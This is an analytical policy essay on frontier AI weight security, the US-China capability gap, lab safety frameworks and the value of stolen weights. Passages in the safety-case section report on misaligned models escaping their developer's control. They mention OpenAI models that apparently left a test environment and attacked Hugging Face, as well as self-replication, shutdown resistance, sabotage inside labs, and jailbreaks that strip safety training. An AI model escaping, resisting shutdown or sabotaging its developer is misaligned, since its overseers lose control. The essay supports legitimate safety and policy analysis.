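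In a 2024 essay quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and most technology companies were far from preventing it. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, contrasted this with the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought the United States could still keep Chinese hackers out. Chavez attributed the disagreement partly to business, since OpenAI sells access to its models, while Meta mainly uses models in its own products and does not want to depend on another company for them.

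Zuckerberg argued that guarding weights would fail, not that China would gain little from stealing them. Someone who agrees that theft is easy but thinks the weights are valuable could just as well conclude that companies need better security.

### Competing for users

Another sceptical argument is that the best model may not decide who leads in AI. In a September analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argued that America's bet on frontier models "could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative". Osaji (2026) made a similar case that month in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*. He thinks China recognises that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the strongest model, and is therefore promoting cheap, open-weight systems that other countries will adopt. *Two Loops* (USCC,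 2026), a US-China commission paper, describes how wide use can lead to improvements that attract more users. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

If leadership depends on adoption, the United States could guard every frontier model perfectly and still lose ground to Chinese companies that win users with their own models. Stolen weights would not help those companies much, since anyone who offers a stolen model to the public risks exposure. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then use the passphrase to recognise a copy.

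A spy agency could still secretly use a stolen model to look for flaws in foreign networks, and Qwen's popularity would not affect what the agency found. Williams and Osaji give the United States a reason to compete on price and openness, but their argument has little bearing on the intelligence value of frontier weights.

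## The safety case, which does not rest on a national lead

Sceptics of the national-lead case ask how much China would gain from an American model. The safety case is about how much harm anyone could do with one, whether the thief is a government, a criminal gang or an employee with a grudge. It depends on five premises:

1. Some models can help people cause grave harm, or could cause it by acting on their own.
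2. The developer can limit that harm only while it controls the weights.
3. Some of the people who might steal the weights would use them more dangerously than the developer does.
4. Those people are able to steal the weights and run them.
5. They could not easily get an equally dangerous model some other way.

To see whether this argument needs an American lead, suppose that a Chinese laboratory draws level with OpenAI and Anthropic, or overtakes them.

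The danger of a model in a terrorist's hands does not depend on which country has the best one. The evidence that current models are dangerous is partly precautionary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as a "High" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" as significantly increasing an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

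Chinese progress doesn't change the developer's need to control the weights either. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, described how the group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Controlling the weights isn't the only safeguard, though. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. Keeping the weights also doesn't guarantee control, since one project collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their companies' rules.

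Whether a thief would be more dangerous than the developer depends on how the thief behaves, not on how advanced the thief's country is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that laboratories whose models can automate AI research defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If a Chinese laboratory joined such a regime, the safety case would not require other members to guard their weights against it, but the national-lead case would still be a reason for American laboratories to do so.

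Whether someone can steal and run a model depends on American security and the thief's resources, and neither changes much if China catches up. Chinese progress matters most to the last premise, about alternatives, because a free model such as GLM-5.3 weakens that premise to the extent that the model can do the same damage as a stolen one.

### Criminals and small states with an unguarded copy

A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than an open-weight model of equal ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the stolen model might have none of the usual mitigations. A company that plans to publish its weights can filter the training data, let auditors examine the model first and release it in stages. A company that expects to keep its weights private may instead leave dangerous knowledge in the model and rely on filters that check each request and answer. A thief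 could run the model without those filters.

Such a thief need not be a great power. Ladish gave the example of Lapsus$, a hacking group whose members were teenagers or not much older. Without advanced hacking tools, it tricked its way into the chip company Nvidia and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. Governments that lack skilled hackers can buy hacking tools. The Israeli company NSO Group sold software that could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. Neither example involved copying terabytes of weights, so they are weaker evidence that such attackers could steal a model than that they could break into a laboratory's systems.

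Developers' security plans take account of what a model could help such people do. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that helps people with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons, and roughly RAND's SL4 for one that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. The Google DeepMind framework introduced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) likewise links dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4.

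Criminals may be more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model, which means tricking it into bypassing its safeguards, than by stealing it. In May 2025 Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, which it applied to models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably, was more likely to cause this than a theft. This is a serious objection to spending heavily on weight security for safety's sake. But a developer can't recall a stolen copy the way it can fix a jailbreak and ban the people who use it. A thief who put the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. And if a model could design a new pathogen, one team with a copy might be enough to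 cause a catastrophe.

### Careless use by a powerful thief

A government with a large AI programme could use a stolen model to build a stronger one, perhaps without the precautions that the original developer had planned. Ladish gave the example of OpenAI's plan to have AI systems of roughly human ability work on making AI safe. An impatient owner could use the same systems to make AI more powerful instead. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people who might lead security projects, describes an extreme outcome in which the thief uses a self-improving model to create a superintelligence and then loses control of it. This would affect other countries as well as the thief's own.

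Ladish expected people willing to steal a model to be less careful with it than its developer. That is plausible for criminals but less convincing for states. Intelligence agencies routinely steal secrets, and the laboratory they gave the weights to might be no more reckless than its American rivals.

Chinese progress weakens this part of the safety case more than any other. If China had equally powerful models of its own, it could use them just as carelessly, however well American weights were guarded. If it were ahead, it would have little reason to steal. A smaller country might be careless too, but it would probably lack the chips for such a project. The argument is therefore strongest when an American laboratory has a model well beyond anything China can build, which is also when the national-lead case is strongest.

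### Models outside their developer's control

A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. If the developer discovers this while it still controls every copy, it can shut the model down or retrain it, but it can't do either to a copy on someone else's machines, whether a thief put it there or the model copied itself. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their test environment.

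OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the ability to replicate and resist shutdown as a research topic, not yet as a risk with its own thresholds. Anthropic had made such abilities a trigger for stronger protections in 2023, but in October 2024 it decided that the ability levels it had first considered did not require those protections. Neither decision rules out that later models could escape.

RAND's security levels are also an imperfect guide to this danger, because they describe human attackers, while a model that tries to escape is already running on the company's computers. *Securing AI from exfiltration* suggests a project to map how a model might escape despite SL3 or SL4 protection. A misaligned model could do harm without leaving. In 2025 Anthropic expected the main danger from models that automate AI research to be sabotage inside the company, which weight security alone would not stop.

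An escaped model would be equally hard to recall whatever China's position in AI and whichever country built the model. People who accept this argument therefore have a reason to want Chinese laboratories to guard dangerous models too. Someone who cared only about the American lead would have little reason to want that.

### Time for safety work

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic value an American lead partly because it gives time to make powerful models safe. Their argument, like the national-lead case, depends on the United States having a substantial lead to lose, so it weakens as the lead shrinks. The argument about a terrorist with a stolen model does not weaken, because it does not depend on having extra time.

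A lead over China may also give an individual American laboratory less time than it seems. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Those others include American rivals. OpenAI and Google are close behind Anthropic, so it could not use America's lead over China to slow down unless they did too.

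Ladish guessed in 2024 that protection against the most capable states might take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would be at a disadvantage in the race against competitors that did not, so Ladish thought governments would have to help.

### When rivals take fewer precautions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both include clauses about rivals' conduct. These clauses apply to competitors in any country, so a careless American company could trigger them as easily as a Chinese one.

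OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a type of dangerous capability if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. (Critical is the level above High, for models that create a new kind of threat.) OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

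It is unclear whether this clause covers weight security, because OpenAI uses the word "safeguards" inconsistently. In a passage about Critical models, safeguards include security controls, but the table of requirements lists security controls separately. For models with High capability in AI self-improvement, security controls are the only protection the table requires, so the clause would have nothing to relax for those models unless it covered security controls. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, says more broadly that the company might adjust "our requirements". On balance, the wording suggests, but does not establish, that OpenAI could relax weight security.

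If the clause does cover weight security, the promise to remain more protective than the rival would require little of OpenAI when the rival publishes its weights, since almost any security is better than none. The main constraint would be the condition about overall risk, which would require OpenAI to judge how much more harm people could do with its stolen model than with the rival's free one.

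OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption and a requirement that more than one person approve access. It has no clause about rivals, but OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. It had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Security at roughly SL4 is one of those recommendations. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to pursue ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

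One of Anthropic's commitments depends directly on being ahead of its competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That argument should follow the industry recommendations, which cover theft, so the commitment extends to weight security. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a comparable model from either a Chinese developer or OpenAI could end it.

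Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. That matters because a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each adds only a little, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

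*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It nonetheless argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep in practice.

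## How far behind Chinese models are

The national-lead case depends on how far behind Chinese models are. Estimates for 2026 models range from under two months to about ten months, mostly because researchers used different tests and developers could have seen some of those tests in advance.

### How test scores become months

One method measures the time between when an American model first reaches a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and when a Chinese model reaches the same score. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores when it came out on January 20, 2025, so the gap on those scores was 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study that compares open models with closed ones, draws about 110 such measurements from 17 benchmarks.

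Two models seldom get exactly the same score, so researchers often have to place a Chinese model between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that the general ability of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, fell between that of GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. That put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Measuring the gap between smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave 6.1 months instead. Trend lines depend less on when individual models happen to be released, but they can hide a sudden change in the pace of progress.

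A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, so general estimates combine several. The main ones come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. Both adapt item response theory, a method for comparing students who have answered questions of unequal difficulty. CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. Epoch's index also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with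 ability, as scaling01 explains.

These gaps measure how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. A thief would care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model, which has to be forecast. The two figures are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate. But if an American laboratory has just made a large jump, the future wait grows, while the measured gap stays the same because no Chinese model has reached the new level yet.

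### General ability

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated the lag at three months, or 7 points. Its comparison of countries showed a longer lag. Since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier had been American.

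The distinction between open and Chinese models probably explains little of the difference between the four-month and seven-month figures. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with Chinese open models only, and the results barely changed for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, Chinese models were notably further behind than open models in general. China's closed models do not seem to have been ahead of its open ones either. In April 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, and the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The seven-month average is probably longer mainly because it includes 2023 and early 2024.

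Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

CAISI measured a longer gap than Epoch did. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It judged the model about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

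CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. These precautions matter because an American agency might seem to have an interest in finding Chinese models weak.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap for V4 Pro had been eight months, but the drop to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had changed its tests. It had dropped abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 had scored 79 percent.

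CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, so scaling01's estimate of a 4.4 to 5.3 month lag is a more useful guide to the model's general ability. That estimate used preliminary scores, and the results were uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

### Public and private tests

Kimi K3 looked much stronger in Moonshot's own figures. The company published results for 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks as an agent, and none tested hacking. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to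 agent tasks and short coding problems.

A model may also do well on a public benchmark because its developer trained it on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern on two software engineering benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of faults in real programs, and PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

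| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

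GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Zhipu had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The difficulty of the tests is part of the explanation, as well as their secrecy. ExploitBench is public, and the American models still did far better on it. The science and mathematics tests are now so easy for all these models that the scores barely differ. Including many easy tests in a comparison will make the models look closer than they are.

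The private results also have weaknesses, and the main ones would exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may run them slightly worse than the developer would. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. American developers also receive the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI whenever someone tests their models through the developers' own services. The researchers nonetheless suspect that the gap in ordinary work is longer than even the private tests indicate, because developers train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. They call this speculation. It is plausible, but American developers train their models this way too.

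### Hacking ability

The most careful public measurement of the gap in hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

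AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than that. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

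The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI built a network of about 20 machines in four sections and laid out a 32-step attack, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts on its own. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it was released.

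AISI trusts the network results less, partly because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep to a plan over such a long task. The simulation is also easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody defends the network and setting off an alarm has no consequences. But the network results may still be more relevant than results on short puzzles, because a model that attacks a network on its own for hours is closer to the danger that worries governments.

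CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so by both institutions' measurements it was about four months behind in hacking. CAISI's measurements put it six months behind overall. Models can improve a lot in a few months, so a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later but matched a model from before those jumps.

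Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious kind of break-in.

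Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, but Moonshot's benchmarks did not test hacking, and Kimi K3 was far behind when the two governments tested its hacking ability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* is therefore misleading when it contrasts the release with Amodei's estimate.

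The four-month lag that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2 is a better reason to think Amodei's range was too long, although AISI's seven-month estimate on the simulated network falls within it. So does the latest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the best models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. However, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview. Amodei's lower figure was about right if Barry's index is the better guide, and a little too high if the comparison with Mythos Preview is.

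### What the same ability costs

A gap in months compares models' best scores and leaves out what they cost to run. Open models may be more useful to an attacker than their scores suggest if they are much cheaper. A full attempt at UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro.

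Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. If that is its true rate and each attempt is independent, ten attempts would give it a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as the best American models have in a single attempt. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and nine failed attacks on a real company would probably alert its defenders.

The price advantage also depends on which American model is used for comparison. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Much of the saving AISI found came from comparing Chinese models with Anthropic's expensive ones.

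### Whether the gap is closing

Sources disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025. Epoch put the average lag for open models at three months and later at four, which suggests little change or a slight widening. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, since the gap in hacking could have changed differently from the gap in general ability.

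Tests also go out of date, which complicates any comparison over a long period. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all past models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. A test that separated the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026, so their scores would be tied and the gap would appear to have closed even if it hadn't.

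News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it look small. Stanford University's annual report put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

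These percentages cannot be converted into months. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's figure compares Claude Opus 4.6's rating of 1,503 with that of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, which was about 40 points lower. The zero point of such a scale is usually arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave the models just as far apart in ability but shrink the gap from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

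### Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

The American models of November 2026 seem to have widened the gap again, although nobody has yet measured by how many months. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In July, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. The difference of more than 18 points is over twice the average gap Epoch found between open and closed models in early 2026, but it overstates China's current deficit if newer Chinese models have improved on Kimi K3.

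GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, biology and law, allows a more direct comparison. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 10.9 percent, so every Chinese model on the leaderboard scored lower. Alibaba and Moonshot had also released new models that month. The real gap may be larger, because safety filters on Astra and Fable lower their scores by blocking some biology and hacking tasks.

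GDPx is also less favourable to Chinese models on price. OpenAI's models gave the best performance for the money at almost every price level, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was competitive only at the lowest prices.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on November 27 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. Zhipu's founder had been more hopeful in June, when he predicted that China would match Anthropic's top model, then Fable 5, before the end of the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). That would have required a Chinese laboratory to match it in less than seven months.

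### The distance to unreleased models

None of these figures measures how far Chinese models are behind unreleased American ones, because every method requires test scores and outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Epoch AI's list of models includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, but has no score for it.

If American laboratories hold finished models longer before release than Chinese ones do, the gap between release dates understates the gap between finished models by the difference in waiting times. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the gap. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how long they hold their own models, so the correction could be smaller, or even negative.

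Mythos Preview provides the best evidence about *a*. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about as highly, did not become available to the public until June 9. Using the public release to date this level of ability would therefore give a date three and a half months too late. The delay was shorter if the February version was weaker than the one Anthropic announced, which it may have been. The America First Policy Institute's estimate of about two months is broadly consistent with this.

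Anthropic let some outsiders test Mythos Preview, the best restricted model, so it can also be compared with models anyone could use. In CAISI's tests, it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. It led GPT-5.5 by only 2 points on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on another set of hacking challenges.

Chinese laboratories could take much longer to match Mythos Preview than the backward-looking gap suggests. In July, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by that measure. That month, scaling01 extended the trend lines of individual Chinese laboratories and projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, more than eight months after its announcement. The trend line for China as a whole gave a lag of 11 months. These forecasts assume that past rates of improvement continue, and the scores for Mythos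 Preview and Kimi K3 were both estimates.

Researchers can sometimes measure a hidden lead once the hidden models are released. In July scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back, and thought their release would end any talk of China catching up. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, later gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 164, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public in July. If the suspicion was right, the hidden models were only two to four points ahead of the best public one. Fable 5.2 then scored eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra, so the hidden lead was probably larger in the weeks before Fable 5.2's release.

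## What stolen weights would add for a country with strong models of its own

A Chinese laboratory that stole an American model would save the time it would take to build an equal one, minus the time it took to get the stolen model working. Chinese progress shortens both times. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the most direct account of what this means for weight security in the post *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*.

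### Greenblatt's argument about DeepSeek

Greenblatt thought some people were reading too much into R1 as a sign that China would be close behind the United States when AI became powerful enough to transform the world. He argued that if such AI came soon, American companies would still have inadequate security, and China would probably steal their models and algorithmic secrets. China would then be close behind even if its own laboratories were mediocre. He likewise expected the United States to steal from DeepSeek if DeepSeek took the lead and stopped publishing its models. Either way, the two countries would have roughly equal models and would differ mainly in how many chips they had and how well they used them.

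Greenblatt conceded that a competitive China makes strong security somewhat less appealing, and especially harder to defend politically. Chinese engineers would also need less time to put stolen models and methods to use. He still thought that small improvements in security were important and that laboratories needed strong security before anyone built superintelligence, preferably earlier.

The post includes a forecast of how well American laboratories will protect models at three levels of ability. Greenblatt had defined the levels in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, where a "10x" model has the same effect as making AI researchers work ten times as fast.

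| Ability of the American model | Expected security | Expected result of an attempted theft |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the labour of AI research tenfold | Perhaps SL3 or lower | Easy for a state that wants the model, although AI may not yet be a top priority |
| Outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task | Perhaps SL4 or lower | Harder, but probably successful |
| Far beyond human ability | Higher, partly because AI helps with security | Probably unsuccessful, even if attackers make an unprecedented effort |

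Greenblatt's forecast of SL3 or lower looks sound so far. Security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, and reaching SL4 would take them two to three years. A lab that built a 10x model in 2027 would therefore probably have about as much protection as Greenblatt expected.

His hope that security will improve in time for models far beyond human ability is less reassuring if China has already stolen a model that can replace human experts. China could use that model to build a superhuman one of its own, so keeping the final American weights safe would delay China only for as long as that work took. The length of the delay would depend largely on chips, which Greenblatt considered the most important difference that theft would leave between the two countries.

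### The gain in months

A simple formula gives the value of a theft in time:

months gained = public gap + distance to the unreleased model − adaptation time, never below zero

The public gap is how long China takes to match the best released American model. Adding the distance from that model to the best unreleased one gives China's lag behind the best model inside an American laboratory. A theft would reduce this lag to the adaptation time. The invented numbers below compare a theft by a country with a weak AI industry to a theft by a country with a strong one.

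| Months | Weak industry | Strong industry |
|---|---|---|
| Public gap | 18 | 6 |
| Distance to the unreleased model | 3 | 3 |
| Lag without a theft | 21 | 9 |
| Adaptation time, or lag after a theft | 6 | 2 |
| Gain from the theft | 15 | 7 |

The country with the strong industry starts a year closer to the frontier, but its gain from stolen weights is only eight months smaller, because engineers who can build good models themselves need four months less to adapt a stolen one.

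The same numbers explain why Greenblatt thought R1 changed so little. A stronger Chinese industry reduces the lag from 21 months to nine if American weights are safe, but only from six months to two if China steals them. Someone who already expected a theft should therefore shorten their forecast of the lag by only four months, compared with twelve for someone who expected the weights to stay safe.

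The case for security depends on how far a theft would advance the country that steals the weights, and that gain falls from 15 months to seven. "Somewhat less appealing" is a fair description of the change, because a seven-month gain would still be well worth a spy agency's effort.

Recent estimates put the public gap at roughly four to nine months, with unreleased models about two months further ahead. Stolen weights would therefore save four to nine months if adapting them took two months, and between zero and five if it took six. The time saved depends as much on adaptation time as on the public gap. Researchers have measured the gap many times, but adaptation time is hardly ever discussed.

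These calculations assume that the thief takes the model on the day its training ends and that the measured gap is a good estimate of how long China will need to match today's best model.

The gap to unreleased models also varies from one release to the next. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cyber defenders and other partners, and withheld wider access until it had done more testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Such periods of restricted access may get longer as governments and companies become more nervous about hacking. A thief would then gain more from stealing a model before its public release.

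### How long adaptation takes

To adapt a stolen model, engineers have to work out how it fits together and make it run well on the chips they have. Kimi K3 shows how quickly this can go when the developer helps. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, 2026, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced same-day support in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A day later Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, ran the model on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which vLLM had not listed as suitable hardware. The 1.56-terabyte model was answering requests eleven minutes after the engineers started the software.

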